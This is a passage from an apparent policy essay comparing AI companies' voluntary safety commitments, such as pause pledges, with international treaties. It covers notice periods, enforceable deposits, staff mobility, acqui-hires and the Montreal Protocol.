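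### How companies differ from states

Other members must agree to any change in a treaty's text, and national parliaments must often approve it, whereas Anthropic's board can change its policy without asking any other company. In this respect, a unilateral company policy is less binding than even a treaty that is easy to leave. But companies could copy treaties' notice periods. Although California's SB 53 allows developers to explain changes afterwards, a company could promise to announce any weakening six months before it takes effect, which would give customers, staff and rivals time to react.

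Companies can also bind themselves in ways that most states wouldn't accept, because courts can make them honour a contract. Suppose several companies agree to a joint pause and each deposits $1 billion, which it loses if it leaves early. If leaving would earn a company an extra $50 million a month, it would need 20 months to recover the deposit, so the deposit is large enough for a short pause but not for one lasting several years. Such a contract would probably need government approval, since a court might otherwise refuse to enforce it as an illegal agreement among competitors.

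The people and assets behind a company's promise can move more easily than those behind a state's. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and other successor states took over its duties under the missile treaty. A firm that buys a whole AI company normally takes on its contracts, but one that hires the staff and licenses the technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection, can avoid taking on the company's promises. Governments also don't expect most of their weapons engineers to move to a rival country because they dislike a treaty, whereas OpenAI came close to losing almost all its staff in a few days. A contract for a joint pause would need terms that cover deals like Microsoft's, or the companies could escape it without formally leaving.

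The explanations Chayes and Chayes give for failure apply to some AI promises. Many company frameworks are vague, and companies may be unable to reach the highest level of security alone. Fines wouldn't solve the security problem, but government assistance might. Promises to pause are different because any company is able to stop training. If a company doesn't stop, the reason is much more likely to be what it would lose by stopping.

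Governments can also make a treaty and apply it to companies through national law, as they did for CFCs with the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies could not withdraw from the protocol themselves. To escape its limits lawfully, a producer had to either persuade its government to withdraw or move to a country outside the treaty, and moving stopped being an option once every country had joined.
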